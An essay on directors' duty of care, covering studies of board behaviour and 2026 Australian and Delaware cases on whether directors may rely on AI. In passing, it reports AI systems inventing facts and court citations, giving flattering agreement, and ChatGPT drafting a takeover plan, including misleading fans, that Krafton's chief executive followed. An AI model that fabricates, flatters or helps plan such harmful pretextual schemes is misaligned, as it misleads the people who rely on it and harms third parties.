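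This work is careful, but it provides little evidence about whether boards became better informed. In its model, directors become more cautious without learning anything. The companies' later accounts are consistent with this, since low-growth Delaware companies cut capital spending and acquisitions in the following year. Board size did not change. Directors' annual fees at high-growth Delaware companies rose by $49 relative to the others, so companies were evidently not paying directors much for extra reading. The share prices reflect what investors expected in early 1985, before boards had had time to change their habits.

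Looking at a longer period doesn't solve this problem. Thompson counts about half a dozen major Delaware rulings within 34 months in the mid-1980s, several of them on hostile takeovers. If boards were better prepared in 1990 than in 1980, nobody could tell which ruling caused the improvement.

Newer studies have similar trouble isolating the effect. Bradley and Chen, in *Corporate Governance and the Cost of Debt*, found that companies that shield their directors from liability have higher credit ratings and borrow more cheaply. They infer that protected directors choose safe strategies that suit themselves, whereas Delaware's legislators expected protection to encourage enterprise. But safe companies may also be more likely to adopt the protection. *Is there a "Dark Side" to Monitoring?*, a study of mergers, links closer monitoring by boards and large shareholders to smaller losses but also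 to smaller gains. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (2025) is an event study of Delaware's 2025 amendments that compares large companies inside and outside the state without adjusting for other differences. It lists several possible explanations for the result, including that investors had seen the change coming.

### Fairness opinions and board minutes

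Studies of the advice that boards buy address the question more directly. Kisgen, Qian and Song (2009), in *Are Fairness Opinions Fair?*, found that 80% of the companies being sold and 37% of the buyers in their sample of mergers had obtained a fairness opinion. Buyers with an opinion paid lower premiums, and those with more than one paid even less. Yet when the deal was announced, their shares did 2.3 percentage points worse than those of buyers without one, perhaps because investors took the opinion as a sign that the board wanted legal cover. Opinions obtained by the companies being sold made no difference to the outcome.

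Most of these boards had exculpation clauses shielding directors from damages for carelessness, yet those selling their companies still bought fairness opinions in four out of five deals. Something other than the threat of damages must have prompted this, perhaps the risk of an injunction, stricter takeover rulings or habit.

Cain and Denis (2013), in *Information Production by Investment Banks*, compared the valuations in fairness opinions with later evidence of value. Sellers' banks showed little or no bias, while buyers' banks tended to overvalue the target. The most prestigious banks were more accurate, and accuracy did not depend on whether the bank's fee was contingent on the deal closing. Share prices also moved when companies published the valuations, so the opinions gave investors new information.

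Neither study is an experiment. Boards decide whether to get an opinion and are more likely to want one for a doubtful deal, so buyers with opinions may have done worse because their deals were worse to begin with. A document can also inform the stock market even if the directors didn't read it before they voted, and Rural/Metro's directors had hardly any time to read theirs.

*What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) analysed the minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. Management presented the board with a single option in 99% of the matters discussed. Boards asked for more information or an update on 8% of the matters, took an initiative of their own on about 8%, and disagreed with the chief executive on 3.3%. Boards did at least one of these things at 63% of meetings.

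The 99% figure is striking because a board can't easily weigh alternatives that nobody has described to it. But eleven partly state-owned companies are an unusual sample, and minutes leave out arguments that directors settled before the meeting and proposals that management dropped after the chairman objected privately. The study also doesn't compare these boards with others facing a greater or smaller threat of liability.

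### Paperwork or thought?

The ruling was unpopular from the start. Daniel Fischel, a law professor at Chicago, called it in 1985 "surely one of the worst decisions in the history of corporate law". He complained that no board would now approve a major deal without a letter from an outside consultant, and that consultants willing to call a large premium fair were easy to find. Bayless Manning, a corporate lawyer, reported the same year that his colleagues considered the decision atrocious. Even a fairly sympathetic commentary, *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule*, predicted more formal procedures and considerable spending on investment bankers.

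The critics seem to have been right about the spending. The finding that sellers' opinions don't change the outcome of deals supports Fischel's view of what the money buys, while Cain and Denis's results count against the stronger claim that the opinions contain no information. Both can be true if the banks produce real information and the boards don't use it. But the cost matters less in a large sale than critics implied. An opinion costing $1 million, to take a round figure, would have used up about 8 cents of the $55 per share that Trans Union stockholders received. The complaint is a good one for a company worth $20 million, where the same fee would be 5% of the price.

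In *Trans Union Reconsidered*, Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller (1988) wrote that virtually every observer of Delaware law would have predicted the opposite result, and argued that the case was essentially about takeovers. On that reading, the ruling concerned how a company gets sold and demanded little of a board choosing a factory site. Grinstein and Rossi's results count somewhat against this. Low-growth companies cut ordinary capital spending as well as acquisitions, and the price effects also appeared among companies that were unlikely to be taken over, which suggests that investors, at least, read the ruling more broadly.

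In 2002, William Allen, Jack Jacobs and Leo Strine, who had all served as judges on the Court of Chancery, criticized the Supreme Court's review of the board's care. They thought the court had announced a test of gross negligence but applied something closer to ordinary negligence. They also opposed the later Technicolor rule on proving fairness. They argued that directors should have to prove fairness only in cases of disloyalty, and that a stockholder who complains of carelessness should have to prove both gross negligence and a resulting loss.

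The history of the cases favours the three judges' proposal, though the empirical studies can't settle an argument about legal tests. Technicolor's directors spent over a decade in litigation and in the end owed nothing. The drawback of the judges' proposal is that a stockholder whose board was uninformed often can't prove a loss, because the board never found out what the company was worth.

The best-known defence of the ruling is law professor Lynn Stout's *In Praise of Procedure* (2002). It starts from the fact that outside directors have little money at stake either way, so their diligence depends largely on conscience. People tend to act conscientiously when it requires little personal sacrifice. Reading the papers and questioning the finance chief takes a few hours, and a director who has done so can make the right decision without further sacrifice. Directors will therefore comply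 with a court that insists on the procedure and leaves the decision alone.

This fits the later history better than a theory based on damages does, because boards kept buying advice and holding long meetings after directors' own money was no longer at risk. It also explains why a rule that almost never makes anyone pay might still matter. Stout's argument depends on directors starting to think when they go through the procedure, and nobody has yet shown that they do. The Israeli minutes give her some support, because in most meetings the board did more than agree. They also suggest that procedure has a limited effect while management almost always brings the board only one option.

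## What have courts said about AI in corporate decisions?

Three 2026 judgments deal with AI in company decisions, but none settles whether a director may rely on AI. In an Australian case about a casino company, the judge warned directors about AI summaries of their board papers, although the events in the case predated ChatGPT. In a Delaware case and a New South Wales case, company leaders used ChatGPT to plan how to push people out of a business. They lost, but probably would have even if a human adviser had drawn up the plans.

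Everything the judge in the casino case wrote about AI was a remark that was not needed to decide the case. Later courts may have to follow the reasoning behind a decision, but they are free to ignore such remarks.

### Who was liable at Star

Star Entertainment is one of Australia's largest casino operators. In December 2022 the corporate regulator, ASIC, sued eleven of Star's current and former directors and executives for breaching their duty of care and diligence. Two executives admitted breaches before the trial. Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court ruled on the other nine in *ASIC v Bekier* on March 5, 2026. He found that the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the former chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin, had breached their duties. He dismissed the case against all seven non-executive directors.

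Much of the case concerned junkets, businesses that bring wealthy gamblers to a casino. Star's largest junket, Suncity, had its own gaming room at the casino, called Salon 95. According to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026), Star's turnover from Suncity rose from about A$2.1 billion in the 2017 financial year to A$5.9 billion in 2019. Star also let customers gamble with China UnionPay bank cards, which UnionPay prohibited, and disguised the payments as hotel and entertainment expenses. Star's bank received misleading statements about the practice.

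Bekier had not dealt properly with a report by the accounting firm KPMG on weaknesses in Star's controls against money laundering, or with the risks of Salon 95. He had also failed to raise the card problem with the board. On the junkets, he invoked Australia's business judgment rule. *Section 180 in action*, by the law firm Mallesons, explains that Lee refused him its protection because he had made no conscious decision for the rule to protect. By his own evidence, Bekier had not considered the matter. Delaware's *Aronson* decision also requires a conscious decision before the business judgment rule can apply.

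Martin was also the company secretary and reported directly to the chairman. She knew of serious risks but told only the chief executive, and Lee held that this was not enough. She had also been involved in misleading the bank.

The non-executive directors won largely because they did not know what Bekier and Martin knew. Lee applied the settled Australian rule that directors may rely on managers without checking their work, unless they know something, or with due care should know something, that would make a prudent director suspicious. The information these directors had was not enough to raise that suspicion. ASIC also hurt its case by overstating, in several places in its pleadings, the danger to Star's casino licences at the time, or by arguing for steps more drastic than Lee thought reasonable, such as ending the junket arrangements.

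Star's directors had less direct access to the facts than the Centro directors, whose own papers contradicted the accounts. One problem with the rule is that a director who reads less also has less to be suspicious about. According to the judgment's official headnotes, which Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment) [2026] FCA 196* (2026) reproduces, it is irrelevant what a hypothetical officer would have done with information that the real one did not have.

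The board's minutes showed little sustained questioning of managers, and Lee described his "sense of disquiet" on reading them. One director, Sheppard, had pressed managers about how they assessed credit, and Lee thought this stood out because such questioning was so unusual.

In June Lee fined Bekier A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years. He fined Martin A$400,000 and banned her for seven years, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026). ASIC had wanted a larger fine for Martin, but Lee thought that amount would be "objectively irrational", according to Lawyers Weekly's *Star's senior lawyer fails to explain away misconduct, court finds*. Both executives filed appeals on July 14. ASIC did not appeal the dismissal of its case against the non-executive directors.

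### Board packs and AI summaries

The non-executive directors argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to read their board papers in full. The packs ran to hundreds of pages, and some critical papers reached them only minutes before a meeting. Lee rejected this argument and repeated the point from *ASIC v Healey*, the Centro case, that a board can control the information it receives.

He was scathing about the packs themselves. Mondaq's *Star decision key learnings for the employment and safety context* quotes his description of "Brobdingnagian electronic document dumps masquerading as board packs". What used to be a modest bundle had become "an electronic publishing project", he wrote in a passage quoted in AICD's *AI and board reporting*, with summaries on top of summaries and annexes underneath. Directors cope by reading what looks central, skimming the rest and assuming that somebody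 would have highlighted anything alarming. Lee thought that managers overfill the pack partly to protect themselves, since they can later point out that the awkward fact was in there somewhere. (His own judgment runs to 501 pages, according to AAP's *Warning to boards as ex-Star boss raked over the coals*.)

He thought it would be "jejune to deny" that many directors use AI informally to prepare for meetings, although research by the Australian Institute of Company Directors suggests that such use is still limited. He did not object to the practice as such, and suggested that "principled and transparent" use could ease the overload. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that he also thought it prudent for boards to discuss any use of AI and adopt a formal policy on it.

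The Governance Institute of Australia reports that the judge warned directors against replacing careful reading with AI-generated summaries. In paragraph 1956 of the judgment, he described the danger as a "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer-generated digests without any agreed policy. He wrote that technology may help directors understand their papers, but "it cannot displace judgment", and the duty of care remains personal.

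These remarks did not affect the result. The case against the non-executive directors failed on other grounds, and no director could have used ChatGPT on Star's board papers in 2019 because it had not been released. An appeal court may never consider the remarks, because the only appeals are by two executives who were found liable for failing to deal with risks and failing to tell the board about them.

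*Healey* is still firmer authority than Lee's remarks, because the duty to read and understand the accounts decided that case. If a director had read only an AI summary of Centro's accounts, and the summary had left out the debt classification, the director would have lost under the 2011 ruling alone. Lee's remarks matter more for less extreme uses, such as using a summary to decide which 60 of 600 pages to read slowly. Lee didn't rule on that, but his view that technology may aid comprehension suggests he would accept it if the director then read the rest with reasonable care.

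A director's private AI summary seems worse than the executive summary that managers already put at the front of the pack, partly because of accuracy but more because of its privacy. All the directors see the managers' summary, and any of them can complain about what it omits. If seven directors each make their own, they may all have read different accounts of the business, and nobody else can tell what was missing. A manager who keeps a serious risk from the board can also be personally liable, as Martin was.

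Sharry and colleagues recommend that managers disclose when they have used AI to prepare board papers, and that directors disclose when they have used it to summarize them. Otherwise, a board could discuss a document that one AI tool wrote, others summarized, and no person read in full.

### How Krafton's chief executive used ChatGPT

Krafton is a South Korean video game company. In 2021 it bought Unknown Worlds, the American studio behind the underwater survival game *Subnautica*, for $500 million plus an earnout, a further payment that depends on how the business performs after the sale. The earnout could reach $250 million. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026), in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, ruled on March 16 that Krafton had broken the purchase agreement when it fired the studio's leaders and took control of the studio. (Will also decided *Dodiya v. Franklin*, the case about Whole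 Earth Brands, later in the year.)

The formula gave Krafton a strong reason to want the next game delayed. Krafton owed $3.12 for every dollar of the studio's revenue above $69.8 million, up to the cap, counting the best four consecutive quarters of the earnout period. The studio would reach the cap at revenue of about $150 million. The sellers had protected themselves with a clause that left the two founders and the studio's president, Ted Gill, in control of operations, including when to launch games. Krafton could fire them only for cause.

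In May 2025, with *Subnautica 2* due for release in August, Krafton's finance team projected an earnout of $191.8 million. Its chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought he had overpaid for the studio and feared looking like a "pushover". He even wrote that, for a director, being one would amount to a breach of fiduciary duty. Then, as Will recounts it:

1. On June 2 Maria Park, the head of corporate development, warned Kim that firing the leaders for cause would probably not cancel the earnout and might bring a lawsuit.
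2. Kim turned to ChatGPT. The answer was that the earnout would be difficult to cancel, which he passed on to Park in frustration.
3. Following a suggestion from ChatGPT, he set up an internal task force, "Project X", to negotiate a deal on the earnout or else carry out a "Take Over" of the studio.
4. He asked ChatGPT what to do if there was no deal. It generated a strategy that included locking down the studio's publishing rights on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, and presenting the dispute to fans as one about quality. It also covered preparing legal materials and keeping key staff.
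5. Over the next month Krafton followed most of these recommendations. It blocked the studio's access to Steam and posted a message on the studio's websites, falsely telling fans that the founders were considering an invitation to return to the game. On July 1 it fired all three leaders, giving as its only reason that they intended to release the game too early.

During the lawsuit Krafton dropped that reason. It argued instead that the founders had secretly gone into semi-retirement and that all three leaders had downloaded large amounts of company data. Under the contract, the question was whether either amounted to an intentional act of dishonesty. Will found that Krafton had known about the founders' reduced roles for months and had accepted them. She thought the downloads were wrong, but the leaders had made them to protect the studio's work from a takeover and had returned the files.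 She called the new justifications pretexts.

Will reinstated Gill as chief executive with full control over the launch, and ordered Krafton to restore his access to Steam. She didn't reinstate the founders, because by then they had left the running of the studio to Gill. She extended the earnout period by 258 days, the length of Gill's absence, from December 31, 2025 to September 15, 2026, and the sellers kept an option to add six more months. She left any money damages, and the question of whether Krafton had deliberately tried to prevent the earnout, for a second phase of the case.

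Will was deciding whether Krafton had kept a contract, not whether its directors had been careful. Korean law would ordinarily govern the duties that Kim owed to Krafton. Will offered no general view on executives who consult chatbots, and Krafton did not argue that following ChatGPT's advice excused it. The breach would have been the same if Kim had got the plan from a consultant.

ChatGPT's first answer to Kim agreed with Park's unwelcome warning on the point that mattered most. Kim then asked a different question, about what to do if negotiations failed, and received a plan. Strohn, writing about the German rules on expert advice, worried about boards that tell their lawyers which answer they want. A person can do this with a chatbot as often as they like, with little effort and without a colleague noticing.

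### Two directors and the wrong kind of law

In the New South Wales case *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, two directors used ChatGPT for a problem that called for a lawyer. Lanmar, an engineering and consulting firm in Canberra, had three equal shareholders, one of which was a company controlled by a director, Drew Landes. The other two directors, Martin Drebber and Peter O'Connor, thought the work was unevenly shared and wanted Landes out. Australasian Lawyer's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm* reports that ChatGPT generated a "resolution framework" for them that treated the dispute as an employment law matter.

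An employer can warn an underperforming employee and eventually dismiss them, but a co-owner with a third of the shares still holds those shares after losing any job at the company. Australian law lets shareholders go to court when the people in control run a company oppressively or unfairly towards them. In July 2026, the Supreme Court of New South Wales found that Landes's company had suffered this kind of oppression.

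The court ordered a sale, which Australasian Lawyer describes as a sale of the company. Sladen Legal's *When artificial intelligence and the law collide* describes it as a forced sale of shares on the open market, which is much the same if it covered all the shares. Two directors who had set out to remove a colleague could no longer count on keeping the business themselves.

Like Krafton, the case doesn't establish that consulting ChatGPT is wrongful. A finding of oppression depends on how the majority treated the other shareholder, and bad advice from a solicitor would presumably not have made that treatment fair. But a layperson could have noticed the error in ChatGPT's advice. Drebber and O'Connor knew that Landes was a fellow director with a one-third stake in the company. A German-style plausibility check should have made them ask why a plan for dealing with an employee applied to him.

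### Chat logs as evidence

Kim's use of ChatGPT helped the other side prove Krafton's real aim. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO's Bot Debacle* (2026) describes the chatbot session as evidence that the official reasons for the firings were pretexts. The frank messages between Kim and his colleagues were also evidence. In late June, a colleague wrote that it might be easier "to just do a takeover", and Kim replied, "Set a date."

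Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the conversation about cancelling the earnout. But he had told Park on Slack, the company's messaging system, about ChatGPT's answer, and had sent the no-deal strategy to another executive, so the court still had both. Will recorded the deletion in a footnote and imposed no penalty for it in this ruling, but it is unlikely to have helped Kim's credibility.

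People may type things into a chatbot that they would not put in an email, because it feels more like thinking than like writing to someone. Sharry and colleagues advise companies to treat AI chats like any other document that a court or regulator might demand, and to preserve them once they are relevant to a case. They also warn that putting confidential legal advice into an outside AI system may waive privilege, the rule that normally keeps a client's communications with a lawyer out of court. An executive who asks a public chatbot whether a contract has a way out may have to disclose the conversation in court, though the same conversation with a lawyer would usually stay private.

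The Star case shows how much written records can matter to directors, although it involved no AI logs. None of the non-executive directors gave evidence in person, and only the former chair swore a written statement, so Lee relied mainly on documents, Mallesons notes. Signed minutes were especially important because Australian law presumes them accurate unless someone proves otherwise.

A chat log could help a director in a similar way. Suppose a director reads a 40-page acquisition paper, then spends an hour asking an AI system to explain the debt terms, find inconsistencies with last year's plan and suggest questions for the finance chief. The log would be better evidence of an informed vote than most minutes, particularly if the minutes show that the director then asked those questions. A log containing only a request for five bullet points, sent ten minutes before the meeting, would help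 the other side just as much.

Neither kind of log can move responsibility to the software. Lee wrote that the duty is personal, Will's orders bound Krafton, and the New South Wales court dealt with the directors who had acted on the advice. But none of these defendants had carefully checked an AI system's output, believed it in good faith and then asked a court to protect them for relying on it. Chief Justice Andrew Bell took up that harder case in *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a lecture he gave in Melbourne two months after the Star ruling.

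## Does relying on an AI system's output protect a director?

Relying on an AI system's output does not by itself protect a director. The reliance rules in Delaware and Australia cover information that comes from people. A director who relies on AI output can therefore use these rules only if an officer, employee, committee or adviser passed the output on and the director had good reason to trust that person or committee. No court has ruled on the point. Mojica (2026) notes in *AI In The C-Suite* that every case so far under section 141(e), Delaware's reliance safe harbour, concerned information that humans gathered and produced.

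A director outside the safe harbour is not automatically liable, since in Delaware a stockholder must still prove gross negligence. Australian directors face a greater risk of liability outside it because their duty is one of ordinary care.

Whether a director is protected depends largely on who presents the software's output to the board. Suppose a supermarket company is deciding whether to buy twelve stores from a rival for $80 million.

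### A director asks an AI system directly

The night before the meeting, one director pastes the board paper into a chatbot and asks whether $80 million is a fair price. The chatbot says yes and gives reasons, and the director votes for the purchase. The director has difficulty meeting almost any of the conditions for protection under section 141(e) of the Delaware Code.

- **Is the AI system a "person"?** The section covers officers, employees, board committees and "any other person". That is wider than "natural person", the term the same statute uses for directors, so it can include a bank or a law firm. But banks and law firms can own property, sign contracts and answer a lawsuit, and software can do none of these in its own right. Mojica concludes that AI fits none of the section's categories.
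- **Did anyone present the output to the corporation?** No. It went to one director's screen, and the rest of the board never saw it.
- **Does it have "professional or expert competence"?** The statute attaches competence to the person giving the advice, so the wording fails again. Even without that obstacle, the director would need some evidence that this system values shops well. A general-purpose chatbot will answer questions about shops, tax and copper prices in the same assured tone.
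- **Who selected it with care?** The selection must be "by or on behalf of the corporation". A director's private subscription doesn't count. A tool like the one that Lloyds Banking Group announced for its boardroom in April 2026, which Bell describes, would have a better claim.
- **Was the reliance in good faith?** Probably, and this is the only condition that the director clearly meets.

Section 141(e) also protects reliance on "the records of the corporation", without mentioning any person. This could cover a sales ledger that software fills in from till receipts, because the ledger records what happened. But a director would have a poor argument that an AI forecast or recommendation is a record because it is saved on the company's servers. If saving a file were enough, directors would never need to meet the section's conditions for relying on experts.

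Australia's section 189 has no catch-all like "any other person", and Bell reads "expert" in that section as meaning a person. An article on JD Supra examines the same question under California's section 309(b), which is also limited to specified people.

The result changes if the director uses the chatbot's answer to prepare questions for the finance chief. The director then relies on the finance chief's replies, which is ordinary reliance on an officer.

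A board could also let the system decide. Lawyers call this delegation, as opposed to reliance, where directors take advice but still make the decision themselves. Section 198D of Australia's Corporations Act lets directors delegate their powers to a committee of directors, a single director, an employee or "any other person", unless the company's constitution says otherwise. Bell concludes that directors can't delegate to AI, because an AI system is not a person under the Act. For the same reason, it can't be a shadow director, someone outside the board whose instructions the directors habitually follow, although another company can be one. A board that leaves a choice to software is therefore solely responsible for it.

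Few boards would do this openly, but the investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures came close. Its algorithm, Vital, had observer status but no vote. The firm's managing director at the time said the board had agreed not to make positive investment decisions without Vital's corroboration. Bell regards this as essentially a veto and finds it hard to reconcile with collective decision-making. Vital could only block investments, so the directors still needed their own reasons for making one, but they had given up the freedom to approve one that Vital's analysis didn't support.

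### An employee or adviser vouches for the result

Now suppose the supermarket's finance chief uses an AI system to value the twelve stores, checks the valuation and presents it to the board.

This fits section 141(e) well, because an officer has presented information to the corporation and the section requires only that directors rely on officers and employees in good faith. (California's rule is a little stricter, since the director must also believe that the employee is reliable and competent in the matter.) If an outside valuer did the same work, the conditions on competence and selection would apply to the valuer, who is a person. According to an article on Mondaq, a board's reliance is reasonable only if the board relies on the people who use and validate AI, not on the output itself.

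It is less clear how much those humans must do. A finance chief who forwards a valuation without understanding it is much like Van Gorkom, who described an agreement he hadn't read. If the directors can see that the finance chief doesn't understand the valuation, for instance because he or she can't answer a simple question about it, they should not expect protection.

A qualified person's assurance can also be worthless, and the client may have no way to tell. Mojica cites *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two lawyers gave a New York court judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented, and stood by them after the judge had questioned whether they existed. Mojica leaves open whether the safe harbour covers directors who rely on experts who rely on AI. In Delaware it probably does if the directors had no reason for doubt, because the section concerns their belief in the expert's competence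 and does not mention the expert's methods.

Bell thinks that a director in Australia may need to believe that an expert is competent in using AI responsibly as well as in their own field. That seems right where the AI system did most of the work. A valuer who knows shops well may not know that a chatbot can invent comparable sales.

He has similar doubts about section 190, which deals with delegation. Under that section, directors answer for what their delegate does as if they had done it themselves. They escape only if they believed two things:

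1. They believed on reasonable grounds, at all times, that the delegate would use the power in line with directors' duties and the company's constitution.
2. They believed, on reasonable grounds and in good faith, that the delegate was reliable and competent in relation to the power. They must also have made proper inquiry if the circumstances called for it.

Suppose the supermarket's board gives its head of property the power to approve small leases, and the head of property lets an AI system approve them all. Bell asks whether the delegate must be competent at the task, at using AI, or at both. He also asks whether this is in substance a delegation to AI, which section 198D doesn't allow and for which section 190 gives no protection. He answers neither question. The first looks manageable, because someone who exercises a power mainly through AI can hardly be competent to exercise it without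 being competent with AI. The second depends on how much the head of property reviews. Reading every lease before approving it counts as exercising the power and never opening them doesn't, but a court would have trouble deciding whether reading every tenth lease is enough.

A director who wants to use section 190 would also have to explain why it was reasonable to trust a delegate who relied on AI, given its known weaknesses. Bell lists false confidence, flattering agreement, bias and invented facts. He cites the Krafton judgment for flattering agreement, although ChatGPT's first answer there was unwelcome. The director's explanation would depend on the decision and on the system, since a system that draws on a closed, carefully curated database is easier to defend than an open one.

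### AI writes the board paper and nobody says so

In the third situation, the finance chief's staff have an AI system write the paper on the twelve stores. The finance chief skims it and signs it, and nothing in the board pack mentions AI.

The directors may be safer here than if they had known about the AI. In Delaware they have relied in good faith on an officer's report, and nobody can fairly accuse them of trusting a chatbot they didn't know about. In Australia they must still assess the paper independently, as they would whoever wrote it. Under the rule Justice Lee applied in the Star case, directors may rely on managers until something would make a prudent director suspicious, such as a paper that values a store the rival closed last year. The mere possibility that somebody used AI probably wouldn't be enough, although each year directors will find it harder to say they never considered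 it.

Bell suggests closing this gap with a board policy. It would require managers to tell the board:

- whether they used AI in preparing reports, advice and recommendations;
- what that involved, including how they obtained the AI-generated information and what they did to verify it;
- whether they consider the information reliable and accurate.

Researchers looked at the 21 largest companies on the Australian stock exchange in April 2026 and found that none mentioned generative AI in its published board charter. Many of the companies reported having internal AI policies that outsiders can't read, so their practice may be better than the charters suggest.

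The part about verification is the most useful. A line such as "AI tools assisted in preparing this paper" will soon appear on every board paper, and directors will stop noticing it. A more useful note would state that an AI system extracted the rents and expiry dates from 212 leases, that two analysts checked the results for 40 leases against the originals and found three errors, and that nobody has checked the other 172. A director with no technical knowledge can see what to ask next. The note also makes a manager personally answerable for a statement about what people did, which is easier to prove or disprove than a statement that the paper is accurate.

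Disclosure does have a drawback for the directors, because they can no longer plead ignorance. If they read that nobody has checked 172 leases and then approve the purchase without asking any questions, a court can hold that against them.

### Can a director assess reasoning that nobody can inspect?

Section 189 protects a director only if they first make "an independent assessment of the information or advice". Bell asks how anyone could do this when the data and reasoning behind an AI system's advice may be unknown and perhaps unknowable. In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, Petrin (2026) distinguishes three things directors may not know: how the tool was designed and on what data, whether it had accurate and complete information for the question at hand, and how it reasoned, including which alternatives it considered.

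Being unable to inspect how an AI system reached its advice is a real problem, but a limited one. The section requires the director to assess the advice, not the process that produced it, and nobody can inspect a surveyor's thinking either. It matters more whether the advice comes with reasons that a reader can check. If an AI system advises that the supermarket can leave one of the leases early and cites clause 14, the director can read that clause, or have a lawyer read it, regardless of how the system found it.

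A forecast is harder to check. If the system predicts that the twelve stores will sell $190 million of groceries next year, the director has no clause to compare that figure with. A language model will give reasons if asked, but they may not be the reasons behind the figure, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the forecast reflects everything relevant. The director can still look at the system's record, such as how close its forecasts came for earlier stores and whether the managers' own forecasts were closer. This takes no technical knowledge, but somebody must have kept the record.

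Bell thinks it "extremely doubtful" that a director who adopts an AI recommendation without assessing it could rely on Australia's business judgment rule.

First, section 180(2) protects directors only if they themselves rationally believe that the decision is in the company's best interests. Bell quotes Justice Elliott's statement in *United Petroleum v Herbert Smith Freehills* (2018) that the reasoning behind such a belief need not be convincing, but that a belief with no arguable reasoning is not rational. A director whose only reason for a decision is that the AI system recommended it may have no reasoning to show.

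The second reason is that the rule covers only conscious decisions, which is also why it did not protect Star's chief executive. On Bell's view, directors who vote for a recommendation without considering it have probably not made a judgment that the rule could protect.

Both arguments are persuasive against blind adoption, but they allow a director to defer to the system for a reason. Suppose a director says that the system forecast sales for the company's last thirty new stores and beat the managers' forecasts for twenty-six of them, and that these twelve stores are similar, so it is sensible to accept its figure. That is more evidence than many directors have when they trust a consultant. The reasoning is arguable and it is the director's own, even though it doesn't cover how the system works.

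Chief Justice Bell's lecture does not bind any court. But he leads the Supreme Court of New South Wales, which hears cases of this kind, and his interpretation stays close to the wording of the Act.

### A tool, an expert or neither

Scholars disagree about what an AI system most resembles in law, and the answer affects how closely a court should examine a board's reliance on it. *AI Judgment Rule(s)* (Langenbucher, 2024) considers three possibilities, using the example of a company that plans to sell shares to the public and wants to predict the price.

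The traditional method is to fit a straight line relating similar listed companies' return on equity to the ratio of their share price to their book value. The company then finds its own return on the line and reads off the ratio. An AI system instead searches the data, without any such theory, for anything that predicts the price, which might include the company's credit rating, the chief executive's looks, the hours of sunshine or the number of coffee shops around the stock exchange. Its prediction may well be better, but some of those correlations will be coincidences, and the directors may never learn which ones it used.

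One view treats **AI as a tool**, like a more powerful spreadsheet. The board must make sure the system is up to market standard and use it properly, and the decision remains entirely the board's. This fits the way courts treat companies' liability to outsiders. Petrin cites a 2024 ruling by a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot. The tool view makes responsibility clear but gives directors no safe harbour. It also fits less well when the system, unlike a spreadsheet, recommends a course of action and the board takes it more or less automatically.

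Another view treats AI as something like an expert, whose advice the board receives and considers before deciding, as it would a banker's. This describes what happens in the boardroom better than the tool view does. But an AI system may not count as a "person", and this view assumes that directors can deal with it as they deal with an adviser.

**AI as neither.** Langenbucher prefers this answer because Section 141(e) and Germany's plausibility check both assume that directors can follow an expert's explanation, or can keep asking until they do. A human expert can say why a chief executive's looks should affect a share price. An explainable AI system can list its variables and their weights, but that doesn't help if the variables look sensible and the mistake is somewhere else. A director who suspects that the data don't fit the company can ask a human expert whether that would change the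 answer, but may get no useful reply from an AI system.

She also wrote in 2024 that people cannot have a real conversation with an AI system, even if language models might make them think they can. This is now partly outdated, because current systems answer follow-up questions, rerun forecasts with different assumptions and point to the documents they used, which covers most of what directors ask of an expert in a meeting. Her objection is still strong for a pure forecasting model, and for a language model that gives a plausible explanation of a number another model calculated.

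In a later paper, *Ownership and Trust*, Langenbucher (2025) stops looking for a single category. She argues that the strictness of a court's review should depend on ownership, meaning how much of the decision the board made itself, and trust, meaning how much discretion the law gives boards on that subject.

| | Board does most of the deciding | Board leaves most of it to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Business judgment | Lightest review: a drug company invests in research after an AI system suggests promising proteins | Stricter review: a board appoints whichever new director the system picks |
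| Obeying the law | Stricter review: a bank uses a lending model that shows its reasons and a short list of known data | Strictest review: a bank automates lending with a model nobody can explain |

She rejects the view of some German scholars that a board gives up its authority whenever it uses AI that nobody can explain. She argues that this happens only if the board commits itself to following the system whatever it recommends, which would be just as wrong with a human adviser. The drug company's directors need to know how reliable the results from AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, are and what it costs to test them, but not how the system reached them. They can then treat the rest as one more uncertainty, like the weather or a competitor's plans.

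The bank can't reason that way about discrimination. Its model may exclude gender, as instructed, but use first names, which give nearly the same information. The directors can't approve the model on the ground that its profits would exceed the likely cost of lawsuits, because they have no discretion to break the law.

This is a sensible way to decide how closely a court should review a board's decision, but it doesn't set out directors' detailed duties, which Langenbucher leaves to later work. The top-right box is the least clear, which is unfortunate because it includes ordinary business recommendations that a board accepts nearly unchanged.

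### Supervising the system beforehand

Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, gives more practical guidance in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), which covers the oversight duty and AI tools used to detect fraud or breaches of the law. He writes that directors don't have to understand a model's internal mechanics, but they must make a good-faith effort to see that people test it and supervise its use. A board that adopts a system, hands the monitoring over to it and never reconsiders that decision may get little protection from section 141(e).

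In *Algorithmic Oversight*, Matera says boards should normally have a manager responsible for the system, regular reports to the board, periodic reviews of the system's performance and limits, and a way to report anything unusual. Directors should also watch for signs that the monitoring is failing. If a fraud detector raises fewer alerts every month while whistleblowers' complaints increase, the detector may be missing the fraud. Liability under the oversight duty requires bad faith, so directors who supervise the system honestly but not very well would not be liable under it.

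His advice is also useful for single decisions. A board can't test a valuation system the night before it votes on buying twelve stores. But if the company uses the same system for every purchase, and a manager reports each year on how its valuations turned out, directors can use those reports to assess its next recommendation. They have no such record for a one-off question to a public chatbot.

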